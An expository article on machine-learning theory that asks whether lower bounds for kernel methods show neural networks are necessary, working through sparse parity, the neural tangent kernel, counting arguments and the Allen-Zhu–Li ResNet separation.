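# Lower bounds for kernel methods, and whether they show that neural networks are necessary

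## Kernel methods, neural networks and the question between them

A kernel method is a machine-learning algorithm that fits a linear predictor on features chosen before it receives any labels. A neural network trained by gradient descent also applies a linear predictor to features, but training can change those features. Lower bounds for kernel methods are theorems showing that, for certain families of functions, every kernel method needs an impractical number of examples or features. Theorists use the term "separation" for such a bound paired with a guarantee that some neural network learns the same family efficiently.

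Interest in the comparison grew from 2018, when theorists found that some very wide networks train almost exactly like kernel methods. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*, asked whether this could explain all of deep learning's success. If it could, practitioners might replace the network with a kernel method, whose training is a convex problem with a well-developed theory. A lower bound for kernel methods identifies functions on which this replacement would fail.

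### What it means to learn a class of functions

A labelled example is a pair (x, y) of an input x, here usually a vector of d numbers, and a label y. The learner receives a sample of such pairs, drawn independently from one distribution, and outputs a function f to predict the labels of new inputs. The population risk of f is its expected loss on a new example, which for the squared loss is the expectation of ½(f(x) − y)². When the labels are +1 and −1, a predictor that always outputs zero has risk ½. Malach and colleagues define a predictor's edge as the amount by which its risk is below ½.

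Learning is hard only when the learner must handle any of many possible target functions, which together form the concept class. It makes little sense to call a single function hard to learn, because a learning procedure could have it built in, and a kernel could use it as its only feature. The most common concept class in this subject is sparse parity. The input is d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the bits in an unknown set S of k coordinates. The label is +1 when an even number of those bits are −1.

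The sample complexity of a class is the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a given error. For sparse parity it can be very small. With d = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets S. Two different parities disagree on half of all uniformly random inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After twenty examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is about 0.02. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that the statistical requirement is in general about k log d examples.

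Searching the candidate sets for the one that fits the examples can take a long time, because the number of sets grows roughly like d to the power k. At d = 50 and k = 10, it already exceeds ten billion. Theorists call a learner efficient when its running time, and with it the number of examples it reads, grows no faster than a polynomial in d and 1/ε, where ε is the target error. Brute-force search is efficient for any fixed k but not when k grows with d, which is why so many theorems about parity concern the exponent of d.

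The distribution of the inputs can matter as much as the class. A crude learner might compute the average product of each bit with the label and keep the k bits with the largest averages. If k = 3 and the bits are independent but biased, each with mean ½, the expected product is (½)² = 1/4 for a bit inside S and (½)⁴ = 1/16 for a bit outside S, so the learner can find S from a moderate sample. On uniform bits, all of these expected products are zero, and the learner does no better than guessing S at random.

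A distribution-specific guarantee covers one fixed input distribution, such as the biased bits above, while a distribution-free guarantee covers every input distribution with the same algorithm. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) defines the latter as an expected error of at most ε for every input distribution and every target in the class. The crude learner has only a distribution-specific guarantee, as its failure on a single bad distribution showed. A kernel designed from unlabelled inputs is an intermediate case, because it is fixed before any label arrives but depends on the input distribution. Malach and colleagues count this as distribution-specific learning.

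### Features and kernels

A linear predictor multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the results and perhaps adds a constant. It cannot compute even the exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Grosse's lecture notes *Linear Classification* give a short proof. A linear rule cuts the plane into two half-planes. If it computed XOR, (0,1) and (1,0) would both lie on the positive side, and so would their midpoint (½,½). The points (0,0) and (1,1) would both lie on the negative side, and so would their midpoint, but that is also (½,½), which cannot lie on both sides.

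Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate makes XOR linearly separable. The score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 equals −0.5 at (0,0) and (1,1) and +0.5 at the other two points, so its sign gives the XOR. The formula is simpler if the bits 0 and 1 are coded as +1 and −1, because XOR is then the product x₁x₂, a parity of two bits. Grosse admits that no systematic method led to the product feature and that no general recipe for good features exists.

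A feature map is a function φ that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of this kind, possibly a very long one. The corresponding kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, a measure of how similar two inputs are in the chosen features. Kernel methods need only these inner products. The reason is that, among weight vectors that fit the training data equally well, they prefer the shortest. Any part of a weight vector at right angles to all the training feature vectors adds length and leaves the predictions on the training data unchanged, so the shortest vector has no such part. It is a combination of the training feature vectors, and the predictor takes the form

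f(x) = c₁K(x, x⁽¹⁾) + c₂K(x, x⁽²⁾) + … + cₘK(x, x⁽ᵐ⁾),

where x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵐ⁾ are the training inputs and c₁, …, cₘ are numbers that the method fits to the labels.

XOR illustrates the formula. With inputs coded as ±1 and φ(x) = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂), the kernel is 3 when the two inputs coincide and −1 when they differ. Suppose the training set is all four inputs and each coefficient is a quarter of the label at that point. At (+1,+1) the four terms are 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4, which add up to 1, the correct label. The same calculation gives the correct label at the other three points.

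In *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2019) count any predictor of this form as a kernel method, however the learner finds the coefficients. Their kernels include the Gaussian kernel, which decreases with the distance between inputs, and several kernels derived from neural networks. In every case, K is fixed and the labels determine the coefficients.

The number of features need not affect a kernel method's computing time. The polynomial kernel (1 + ⟨x, x′⟩)ᵏ takes about d operations to evaluate, although its feature vectors contain every product of up to k coordinates, on the order of dᵏ entries. But the method also needs enough examples to learn from. Let R be the greatest length of any feature vector, and suppose that a good predictor has a weight vector of length at most B/R. By the standard guarantee that Malach and colleagues use, on the order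 of B²/ε² examples then suffice to come within ε of that predictor's risk. This guarantee is not useful if all the good predictors have enormous weights, even when the kernel is quick to evaluate.

One can also count features and ignore lengths. Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, describes the method as finding functions Φ₁, …, Φᵣ such that every target in the class is the sign of some weighted sum of them, and then learning the weights. The smallest possible r is the dimension complexity of the class. Efficient algorithms exist for learning the weights, so the running time is polynomial in r and the input length as long as the functions are quick to compute. Either way, the features must work for every target in the class, because the learner chooses them before seeing any labels.

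### Neural networks and the kernel they start from

A two-layer network with N hidden units, or neurons, computes

f(x; θ) = α · (a₁σ(⟨w₁, x⟩) + … + a_N σ(⟨w_N, x⟩)).

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function, often the ReLU, max(0, t). Each wᵢ is a vector of hidden weights, each aᵢ is an output weight, α is a scale factor, and θ stands for all the weights. The last step is linear in the features σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩).

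Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the average loss on the training examples and η is a small step size. At each step, every example adds a multiple of its input x to the hidden vector wᵢ, and the sign and size of that multiple depend on the current prediction error. The labels therefore affect the hidden weights and change the features, a process called feature learning that has no counterpart in kernel methods.

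If the hidden weights never change during training, the network reduces to a kernel method. For example, we can draw w₁, …, w_N at random, freeze them, and train only the output weights. The feature map is then the list of values σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), called random features, divided by √N to keep its length stable. The kernel is the average over neurons of σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)σ(⟨wᵢ, x′⟩). Rahimi and Recht (2007) introduced random features in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. They drew features whose inner products approximate a kernel the user has already chosen, then ran a fast linear method on those features.

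The neural tangent kernel (NTK) lets the hidden weights move, but only slightly. Near the initial weights θ₀, the first-order Taylor expansion of the network is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ⟨θ − θ₀, ∇f(x; θ₀)⟩,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is not linear in x, but it is linear in θ, so it is a linear predictor with feature map ∇f(x; θ₀). The NTK is the kernel of that map. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, split the gradient for a two-layer network into two blocks. The derivatives with respect to the output weights are the N random features just described. The derivatives with respect to the hidden weights are the vectors aᵢσ′(⟨wᵢ, x⟩)x, which supply another Nd features. All of them depend on the random initial weights and none on the labels. (Malach and colleagues include the initial output f(x; θ₀)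 as one further feature.)

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), the paper that introduced the kernel, proves that the expansion stays accurate through training in the limit of infinite width. A finite network's kernel is random at the start and changes during training, but as the width grows, it converges to a fixed formula and stops changing. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a fully trained ReLU network of finite but sufficient width gives essentially the same prediction at any given point as kernel regression with the NTK.

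This effect requires a suitable scale factor α as well as large width. Suppose α = 1/√N. Moving one hidden weight by a small amount δ changes the output by about δ/√N, so if all N neurons change in ways whose effects add up, the output changes by about √N·δ. Correcting an error of order 1 then requires each weight to move only about 1/√N, so the features of a very wide network barely change. With α = 1/N, the total change in output is only about δ, so the weights must move by an amount that does not shrink with width, and the features change.

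Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, made this precise and named the first behaviour lazy training. They work with a ratio that is small when the loss can fall substantially before the gradient features change. For two-layer models with suitable random initial weights, its expected size is at most of order 1/√N + 1/(Nα). Both terms vanish as the network widens if α = 1/√N, but the second stays at 1 if α = 1/N, so the bound then does not show that the ratio is small. They also found that lazy training occurs in models other than neural networks. Almost any smooth model whose initial output is zero will follow its own linear approximation over a fixed training time if its output is multiplied by a large enough constant.

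Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the 1/N scaling, known as mean-field scaling, a name taken from physics. With this scaling, the network again has an infinite-width limit, but the limit is nonlinear, and the whole population of neurons shifts during training. Whether an infinitely wide network is a kernel method therefore depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. This affects how to read any lower bound for kernels, because a network in the lazy regime is close to a kernel method and shares its limits. Any advantage of networks has to come from training in which the features change.

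### Why parity is the standard test

On uniform bits, two different parities have zero correlation, meaning the average of their product is 0. A guess with k − 1 of the k correct coordinates and one wrong one therefore agrees with the labels half of the time, no more often than a guess with no correct coordinates. Barak and colleagues connect this property to the difficulty of learning parities for algorithms that rely on noisy averages over the data.

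A kernel method can include every sparse parity by taking as features all products of k distinct coordinates. Every target in the class is then a single feature with weight 1, as XOR was. For d = 50 and k = 3, however, the feature vector has 19,600 entries of size 1, so B² in the sample guarantee is also 19,600, while about twenty examples identify the parity in principle. This comparison proves nothing about kernels in general, because 19,600 comes from an upper bound on what one choice of features needs. Another feature map might do better, and ruling that out requires an argument that covers every feature map at once.

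Gaussian elimination also solves parity efficiently, and it resembles neither a kernel method nor ordinary network training. In 0/1 coding, the label is the sum of the bits in S, modulo 2, so each labelled example is a linear equation in d unknowns that record which coordinates belong to S. Somewhat more than d random examples usually determine all the unknowns. Elimination then solves the system in polynomial time, even when S is large, but it needs clean labels. Barak and colleagues report the general belief that if a small random fraction of the labels are flipped, every algorithm needs time of order d raised to some constant multiple of k.

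### The question in two parts

The mathematical part of the question is whether there are concept classes that neural networks can learn efficiently but no kernel method can. In 2019, Allen-Zhu and Li asked for such a class that the network could learn without any assumption on the inputs. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed a sharper version as an open problem at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). If gradient descent on a well-behaved network learns a class under every input distribution, must some linear model on fixed features be able to learn it too?

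The word "well-behaved" is necessary because, as Barzilai points out, one can build highly specialised networks whose training simulates other algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination. A network that simulates Gaussian elimination would learn parities, but its success would be evidence about that algorithm and very little evidence about neural networks as people use them. But the restriction to "natural" networks has no exact definition, so a reader who doubts a separation may reasonably ask how natural its network is.

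The other part is whether an affirmative answer would make neural networks necessary. Kernel methods are only one kind of alternative. Even if no kernel method learns a class efficiently, showing that only a neural network does would require ruling out every other kind of learner, including those that adapt their features to the labels without training a network.

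## How to prove that no kernel can learn a class

The standard proof that no kernel method can learn a class efficiently is short and applies to every feature map. Given the training inputs, a kernel method can only output functions from a low-dimensional space, and such a space cannot closely approximate many mutually orthogonal target functions.

### The counting argument

Once the kernel K and the N training inputs are fixed, every predictor the method can output is a linear combination of the same N functions K(x, x⁽¹⁾), …, K(x, x⁽ᴺ⁾), and the labels affect only the coefficients. All possible predictors therefore lie in one linear space V, of dimension at most N, that does not depend on the labels.

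The inner product of two functions f and g is the average of f(x)g(x) over the input distribution, and the squared norm ‖f‖² is the average of f(x)². Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. The expected squared error of f on a target h is ‖f − h‖², the squared distance between them. Suppose the class contains M targets h₁, …, h_M that have norm 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Parities on uniform bits meet both conditions, because the square of a parity is always 1 and the product of two different parities averages to zero.

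The function in V closest to a target h is its orthogonal projection Ph. By Pythagoras, the error that remains is 1 − ‖Ph‖², so ‖Ph‖² is the share of the target that V captures. Now choose an orthonormal basis e₁, …, e_r of V, where r is at most N. The captured share of hⱼ is the sum of ⟨eᵢ, hⱼ⟩² over the r basis functions. Adding up these shares for all M targets gives

Σⱼ ‖Phⱼ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨eᵢ, hⱼ⟩² ≤ r ≤ N.

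The first inequality follows from Bessel's inequality. For each i, the numbers ⟨eᵢ, hⱼ⟩ are the coordinates of eᵢ along M perpendicular directions, so their squares add up to at most ‖eᵢ‖² = 1. On average, V therefore captures at most N/M of the targets' squared norm, and the average squared error is at least 1 − N/M. A predictor that always outputs zero has squared error 1, so with the loss halved, as in the definition of edge, the average edge is at most N/(2M).

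A case with three bits shows where the captured share goes. Let the targets be x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, let the kernel be (1 + ⟨x, x′⟩)², and let the only training input be (1, 1, 1). Then V consists of the multiples of

(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² = 4 + 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃),

whose squared norm is 16 + 12 + 12 = 40. Its inner product with each target is 2, so it captures 4/40 = 0.1 of each, or 0.3 in total, against a limit of 1. The rest of its length lies along constant and linear terms that are no use for these targets. A kernel with only the pair products as features gives the function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ instead. Its squared norm is 3, it captures 1/3 of each target, and the total reaches the limit.

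The same is true for any d and k. The kernel whose features are all products of k distinct bits captures exactly N/M of the target on average, if its N functions are linearly independent. Ordinary training also finds the projection. For this kernel, the inner product of K(·, x⁽ⁱ⁾) with a target is the target's value at x⁽ⁱ⁾, which is the label, so the shortest weight vector that fits the labels gives the best predictor in V. The obvious kernel for sparse parity is therefore the best one, and each example adds only 1/M of the target on average.

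| Class | M | Examples needed for average error 0.9 | Examples needed for average error 0.5 | Examples that leave under 0.01 wrong candidates on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-sparse parities, 30 bits | 4,060 | 406 | 2,030 | 19 |
| 3-sparse parities, 50 bits | 19,600 | 1,960 | 9,800 | 21 |
| 5-sparse parities, 100 bits | 75,287,520 | 7.5 million | 37.6 million | 33 |

The last column comes from the halving argument for brute-force search. If the class contains parities of every size, M is 2ᵈ. For 30 bits, that is more than a billion. Gaussian elimination learns that class from slightly more than 30 clean examples.

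The argument also works with features in place of examples. A learner with p fixed features and unlimited data can only produce functions in a space of dimension p, so its average error is at least 1 − p/M. For example, the NTK of a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units and 100 inputs has about 101,000 features, which can capture at most 0.13% of a 5-sparse parity on average.

### What the proof assumes

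The kernel must be fixed without using the labels, but it can depend on everything else. It can be random, perfectly suited to the input distribution, and even dependent on the training inputs, because V would still be the same for every target. Unlabelled data therefore cannot help a kernel method avoid the lower bound. Failure on one input distribution also rules out distribution-free learning.

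The proof holds however the learner finds the coefficients, because it assumes the learner has the best ones. In *Approximate is Good Enough*, Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) use the representer theorem to show that the learned weight vector lies in the span of the training examples' feature vectors. The theorem applies to every rule that trades off training loss against the length of the weight vector, including rules that limit the length, penalize it, or choose the shortest vector that fits the data exactly.

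The theorem does not cover learners that measure the size of the weights differently. Kamath and colleagues point out that ℓ₁ regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, can learn any finite class from a feature map with one feature per target. It can select a single feature, even one outside the span of the N kernel functions. But it cannot work through inner products alone and has to search all the features explicitly (75 million in the last row of the table), which makes it little different from brute-force search.

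The bound has to average over targets, because a kernel can always be designed to fit any single target. The average still limits how well the kernel can do on most targets, not just the worst one. If V captures an average of N/M of a target's squared norm, it can capture half or more for at most a fraction 2N/M of the targets. With 406 examples on 30 bits, the squared error is therefore above 0.5 for at least 80% of the 3-sparse parities. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a bound of this type for at least 99% of the functions in the class they built for residual networks.

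The bound extends to targets that are not exactly orthogonal. Kamath and colleagues show that if λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the M × M matrix of inner products between targets, the average squared error is at least λ(1 − N/M). When the inner products between distinct targets are all at most 1/(2M) in absolute value, λ is at least ½, so the bound shrinks by at most a factor of two. The largest M for which a class contains M such targets is its statistical query dimension, which theorists introduced to study learners that see approximate averages instead of individual examples.

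Having many nearly uncorrelated targets makes a class hard for kernels, but the same property makes parities on uniform bits hard for algorithms that rely on noisy averages, and gradient descent is close to being one of these. A separation therefore needs a class with a large M that gradient descent can still learn.

A more serious limitation is that the bound applies to squared error and doesn't directly limit classification mistakes. The predictor 0.05·h has squared error 0.95², or about 0.90, but its sign is correct on every input. A kernel method could in principle have a squared error as large as the bound requires and still classify every input correctly.

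Kamath and colleagues explain why this gap is hard to close. Suppose someone proved, for an explicit class, that the number of features needed for approximate classification grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits describing an input and a target. The proof would imply an equally strong lower bound on the size of depth-two threshold circuits, which are two-layer networks whose units output only the sign of a weighted sum. Complexity theorists had sought such a bound for decades, and in 2020 the best known lower bound for an explicit function of n bits was about n^1.5.

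Kamath and colleagues could prove only a much weaker result for classification. Their class consists of the d functions that each return a single input bit. A direct learner needs on the order of log d examples to find the right bit, while a kernel method needs on the order of d. The gap is exponential, but d examples are not many for a learner that must read d bits per input. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of proving stronger bounds for classification may be why work on deep learning and kernels had concentrated on squared loss.

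### Infinitely many features with bounded weights

Some kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel, have infinitely many features. The bound in terms of examples still applies to them, because N training inputs give only N functions, but the bound in terms of features becomes useless. For a learner with unlimited data, theorists therefore limit the size of the weights instead. As in the standard sample guarantee, let R be the greatest length of a feature vector and allow weight vectors of length up to B/R. Malach and colleagues show that if such predictors reach an edge of γ on every target in an orthogonal class, B² must be at least a constant times γ³M.

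The proof reduces the problem to a finite number of features. A random projection compresses the feature vectors to p coordinates and changes a typical prediction by about B/√p. If p is of order B²/γ², the compressed kernel keeps an edge of at least γ/2, so by the counting argument, p must be at least γM. B² must therefore be at least of order γ³M.

For orthogonal targets, a calculation gives a slightly stronger result. Let vⱼ be the average of hⱼ(x)φ(x). The edge of a predictor with weights w is at most its correlation with the target, ⟨w, vⱼ⟩, which is at most (B/R)‖vⱼ‖. Bessel's inequality, applied to each coordinate of φ, shows that the squared lengths ‖vⱼ‖² add up to at most R². The average of ‖vⱼ‖ is therefore at most R/√M, and the average edge is at most B/√M. For 5-sparse parities on 100 bits, an edge of 0.1 requires B² to be at least about 750,000. The kernel of all five-fold products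 reaches that edge with B² of about 840,000, so no other kernel could do it with a much smaller B².

### Kernels with no preferred direction

The counting argument cannot show that a kernel fails on one particular target. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) obtains results for individual targets by restricting the kernel. It assumes that the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d and that the kernel is rotation-invariant, meaning that applying the same rotation to both inputs does not change K(x, x′). The Gaussian kernel has this property, and so does the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth if the initial weights are independent Gaussians whose variance depends only on the layer.

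They express the result in terms of polynomial degree. Any target splits into the polynomial of degree at most ℓ that fits it best and a remainder orthogonal to all such polynomials. If the number of examples is below d^(ℓ+1) by a small power of d, no rotation-invariant kernel method can capture a meaningful part of the remainder, however it chooses the coefficients. A matching theorem covers kernel ridge regression, which minimises squared training error plus a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Between roughly d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, it learns the part of degree at most ℓ almost perfectly and nothing else, under mild conditions on the kernel. For d = 100, the theorem suggests that a few thousand examples give the linear part of the target and that the quadratic part arrives at around ten thousand. (The theorems hold in the limit of large d, so these thresholds are only approximate.)

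Symmetry links this result to the counting argument. Rotating the target has the same effect on the error as rotating the training inputs the opposite way, and rotation does not change the distribution of the inputs. The expected error on one target therefore equals the average error over all its rotated copies. If the target is a polynomial of degree k orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree, its copies spread evenly over a space of dimension D ≈ dᵏ/k!. On average, N kernel functions can capture at most a fraction N/D of the target.

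For d = 100 and k = 3, the dimension is 171,600. The function x₁³ − 3x₁ is almost exactly a target of this kind, although it depends on only one coordinate. With 17,160 examples, a rotation-invariant kernel method still has an expected error at least about 90% as large as the zero predictor's. The kernel treats all directions alike, so it needs as many examples as it would if the cubic could point in any direction.

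Ghorbani and colleagues also checked the corresponding theorems for networks with finitely many neurons. Random features failed to beat a constant predictor on a quadratic, the sum of squares of half the coordinates minus that of the other half. Features from the hidden-weight derivatives, which form the larger block of the NTK, learned the quadratic but failed on a cubic, the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. They then placed the hidden weights of a two-layer network along the coordinate axes by hand and fitted only the output weights, which brought the error on the cubic well below that of the constant predictor. This shows that a moderately sized network can represent the cubic, but not that gradient descent would find those hidden weights.

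Gradient descent can learn a target consisting of one neuron with far fewer examples than a rotation-invariant kernel needs. Let the label be σ(⟨w*, x⟩) for an unknown unit vector w* and a known nonlinear function σ. If σ is not a polynomial, the target has components of arbitrarily high degree. For any fixed power of d, such as d¹⁰, the error of a rotation-invariant kernel trained on that many examples therefore stays above a positive constant. Gradient descent on a single neuron σ(⟨w, x⟩) fits only d weights. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a theorem of Mei, Bai and Montanari showing that, under technical conditions on σ, about d log d examples are enough, and the error with n examples is then of order (d log d)/n.

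The comparison is fair even though the network has exactly the form of the target, because the lower bound also covers kernels designed with full knowledge of σ. These kernels are designed without knowledge of the direction w*, which the network learns from the labels by gradient descent.

An error that is bounded away from zero can still be small, however. For the ReLU, expanding σ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for Gaussian inputs, gives the limiting errors. The target's variance is about 0.341, of which the part above degree 1 contributes 0.091 and the part above degree 2 contributes 0.011. A suitable kernel therefore explains about 73% of the variance once it has well over d examples and about 97% once it has well over d². The expansion has no cubic term, so the next improvement comes only at around d⁴ examples. A user content with 97% would notice little difference between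 the kernel and gradient descent, except that the kernel needs more examples. Gradient descent has a decisive advantage only if the user needs a very small error, or if σ has most of its weight at high degree.

### One ReLU neuron and its bias term

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, aimed for an exponential bound on the same kind of target. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the target is max(0, ⟨w*, x⟩ + b*), a ReLU neuron with bias b*. The learner draws r features from any fixed distribution and combines them with weights u₁, …, u_r. The features can be deep random networks or kernel functions centred on sampled inputs, as long as their norms are not exponentially large.

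The argument begins with a linear target ⟨w*, x⟩ of norm 1 and r features ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ in random directions, where x has dimension d. The features span a random subspace, and if r is at most d/2, then with overwhelming probability at least a quarter of the target's squared norm lies outside it. Choosing the features in advance is only a modest handicap here, since about d of them would be enough.

Yehudai and Shamir prove that, for some w* of length d³ and some b* of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, approximating the ReLU neuron to within a squared error of 1/50 requires the number of features r times the largest weight size |uᵢ| to be exponential in d. If each feature first multiplies the input by a random matrix, as a randomly initialised network does, the result holds for every w* of that length.

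The proof uses a function ψ that oscillates like a sine wave. If w is a random vector with large norm, ψ(⟨w, x⟩) has an exponentially small squared correlation with any fixed function, so a combination of fixed features with moderate weights cannot approximate it. But ψ is a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons and a constant. If such combinations could approximate every one of these neurons well, adding them up would approximate ψ well too, so they must fail to approximate at least one neuron well.

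Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the dependence on weight size was unnecessary. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by using the statistical query dimension to show that the number of features alone must be exponential in d. Their proof puts the result in the same framework as the bound for parities.

The lower bound may not establish a separation between kernel methods and neural networks. Malach and colleagues pointed out that it depends crucially on the bias term b*, while the theorems showing that gradient descent learns a single ReLU neuron assume that there is no bias term, so the positive and negative results concern different targets. Yehudai and Shamir had noted the omission in a footnote and did not expect it to be a real obstacle. In 2021 Malach and colleagues reported two possible repairs, both then unpublished. One was a proof that gradient descent also succeeds with a bias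 term, and the other was a lower bound that doesn't require one.

The scale of the target is a further difficulty. With weights this large, the outputs can be of order d⁴, so the squared error of the zero predictor can be of order d⁸. When Malach and colleagues rescale the problem so that the zero predictor has constant error, the threshold of 1/50 shrinks to order 1/d⁸. The theorem shows that fixed features cannot approximate the neuron to that relative accuracy, but it does not exclude a fit that most users would call excellent.

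The single-neuron comparison of Ghorbani and colleagues avoids both problems because its target has a weight vector of length 1 and no bias term. But it covers only rotation-invariant kernels, and it shows only that no fixed polynomial number of examples is enough, which is weaker than an exponential bound.

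## The ResNet argument: learning a simple signal first and building on it

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for a lower bound that covers every kernel, not only rotation-invariant ones, and a network that learns the same functions whatever the input distribution. They chose targets with a simple part and a complicated part that is easy to learn once the simple part is known. A network can learn the simple part first and then use it as a feature, which a kernel method can't do.

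### The target and the network

Each target has the form

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)).

F and G are small two-layer networks with smooth activation functions. F turns the d-dimensional input into k numbers, and G turns those into k others. Allen-Zhu and Li call F(x) the base signal and G(F(x)) the composite signal. The factor α lies between 0 and 1, so the base signal makes up most of the label. The loss is half the squared distance between the network's output and the label, which is a vector of k numbers.

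For a small example, suppose the inputs are ±1 bits, F picks out the two bits x₁ and x₂, and G multiplies them. The label is then (x₁ + αx₁x₂, x₂ + αx₁x₂). With α = 0.1, the first entry is ±1.1 or ±0.9. Its sign is always x₁, and the parity term x₁x₂ shifts the entry by only 0.1.

The learner is a residual network, or ResNet, which has a skip connection that adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. In the form that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, it computes

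h(x) = Aσ(Wx + b₁) and out(x) = h(x) + Aσ(Vh(x) + b₂),

where σ is the ReLU. Training changes the hidden weights W and V and the biases, while A keeps its random initial values. Training every layer can, with careless settings, amount to training only the last one, which is a kernel method. The vector h(x) has only k entries, so the second hidden layer works with k numbers instead of all d inputs.

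To measure complexity, Allen-Zhu and Li expand each activation function in F and G as c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + … and add up (i + 1)|cᵢ|, times a large constant. Sines, exponentials and low-degree polynomials have constant complexity. The definition fixes the length of the weight vectors, so any extra length B has to go into the activation function, where it multiplies cᵢ by Bⁱ. A linear function with a weight vector of length √d therefore has complexity of order √d, and its tenth power has complexity of order d⁵. C_F and C_G denote the complexities of F and G. (A stricter measure determines how wide the network must be.)

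### What the network can learn

The positive theorem concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with one step per fresh example. If α is below roughly 1/C_G, then for any input distribution and any δ above roughly (αC_G)⁴, SGD reaches population risk δ with about C_F²/δ² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The running time is polynomial in C_F, C_G and 1/α. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that x and F(x) have length 1, and a more general version relaxes this. If no target in the class fits the labels exactly, the network's risk is at most a constant multiple of the best target's, plus a term of order α⁴.

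The number of examples depends on the complexity of F but not on that of the composition G(F), which can be far larger. Yet the network learns most of G(F) too. A learner that found F exactly and ignored G(F) would be wrong by about α, so its squared error would be about α², whereas the network's is near α⁴.

Allen-Zhu and Li call the process forward feature learning. At the start of training, h(x) is close to zero. The base signal is the largest part of the label, so W learns to produce it. The composite signal acts as an unexplained error of size α when the first layer is trained, and h(x) ends up within about α of F(x).

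The skip connection then adds h(x), which is also the second layer's input, directly to the output, so the second layer only has to supply what is missing. Because G is smooth, an error of α in its input changes G by an amount of order α. The label contains the composite signal multiplied by α, so the output is wrong by about α², and the squared error is about α⁴. With α = 0.1, h(x) is off by about 0.1, the output is off by about 0.01, and the squared error is about 0.0001.

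SGD trains both layers from the beginning, using only the summed label, with nothing to indicate which part of it is F. However, the theorem sets a smaller learning rate for V than for W, by a factor of about (αC_G/C_F)² in simple cases.

Training the layers one after the other would not give the same result. If we trained W first and then froze it, the first layer would stop at h(x) = F(x) + αR(x), where R is an error that can depend on all d inputs. To remove this error, the second layer would have to compute R(x) from the k numbers in h(x). That may be impossible, in which case the output would keep an error of order α. If W instead keeps training alongside V, its gradients come from the error of the whole output, so it can correct the part of αR(x) that V cannot remove.

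However, training both layers together need not make h(x) itself more accurate. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the first layer may still produce F plus α times some function R, while the second layer supplies G(F) − R, so only their sum is right. Their follow-up work on backward feature correction shows how the first layer can improve further, which removes the α⁴ limit.

The proof also shows that this network remains close to a kernel method. For a given input to a hidden layer, training switches only a small share of that layer's ReLUs on or off, so each hidden layer on its own behaves much like a model with fixed features. But the second layer's input moves from near zero to near F(x) during training, so the second layer is in effect a kernel method applied to features that the first layer has learned.

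### A polynomial of degree 10

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the saving with Gaussian inputs of length about 1. F consists of two linear functions, ⟨w₁, x⟩ and ⟨w₂, x⟩, whose weight vectors have length √d, so their values are of order 1. G is a polynomial of degree 10 with constant coefficients. C_F is then of order √d and C_G is constant up to logarithms. To reach a risk of order α⁴, the network needs about d/α⁸ examples, which is of order d for any fixed α.

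Earlier guarantees depended on the complexity of the whole composition, here d⁵, and the number of examples grew with its square, so they required about d¹⁰ examples to get the error meaningfully below α, even for a target as simple as ⟨w₁, x⟩¹⁰ − ⟨w₂, x⟩¹⁰. A general polynomial of degree 10 has about 47 trillion coefficients in 100 variables but only 66 in two. Once h(x) is close to F(x), the second layer has to solve only the two-variable problem.

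Allen-Zhu and Li note that a specialised method, matrix sensing, would need only about d⁵ examples to learn this target, rather than d¹⁰. Matrix sensing recovers a low-rank matrix from linear measurements. It applies here because ⟨w, x⟩¹⁰ is the square of ⟨w, x⟩⁵, so the target's coefficients fit into a rank-2 matrix with d⁵ rows and columns, which is determined by only about 4d⁵ numbers. Someone who knew the form of the target could also search directly for w₁ and w₂, but the loss is highly non-convex and there is no apparent efficient way to minimise it.

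In this example, d¹⁰ is what particular earlier guarantees require. Allen-Zhu and Li used a different class to show that every kernel method needs many examples.

### What kernels and fixed features cannot learn

The hard class is built on parities. The learner receives d input bits, of which the first d₁ are uniformly random and the rest can have any distribution. The target depends on an unknown set S of k of the first d₁ bits. For each i in S, one output equals xᵢ plus α times the product of all the bits in S. The base signal is the list of these k bits, and the composite signal is their parity.

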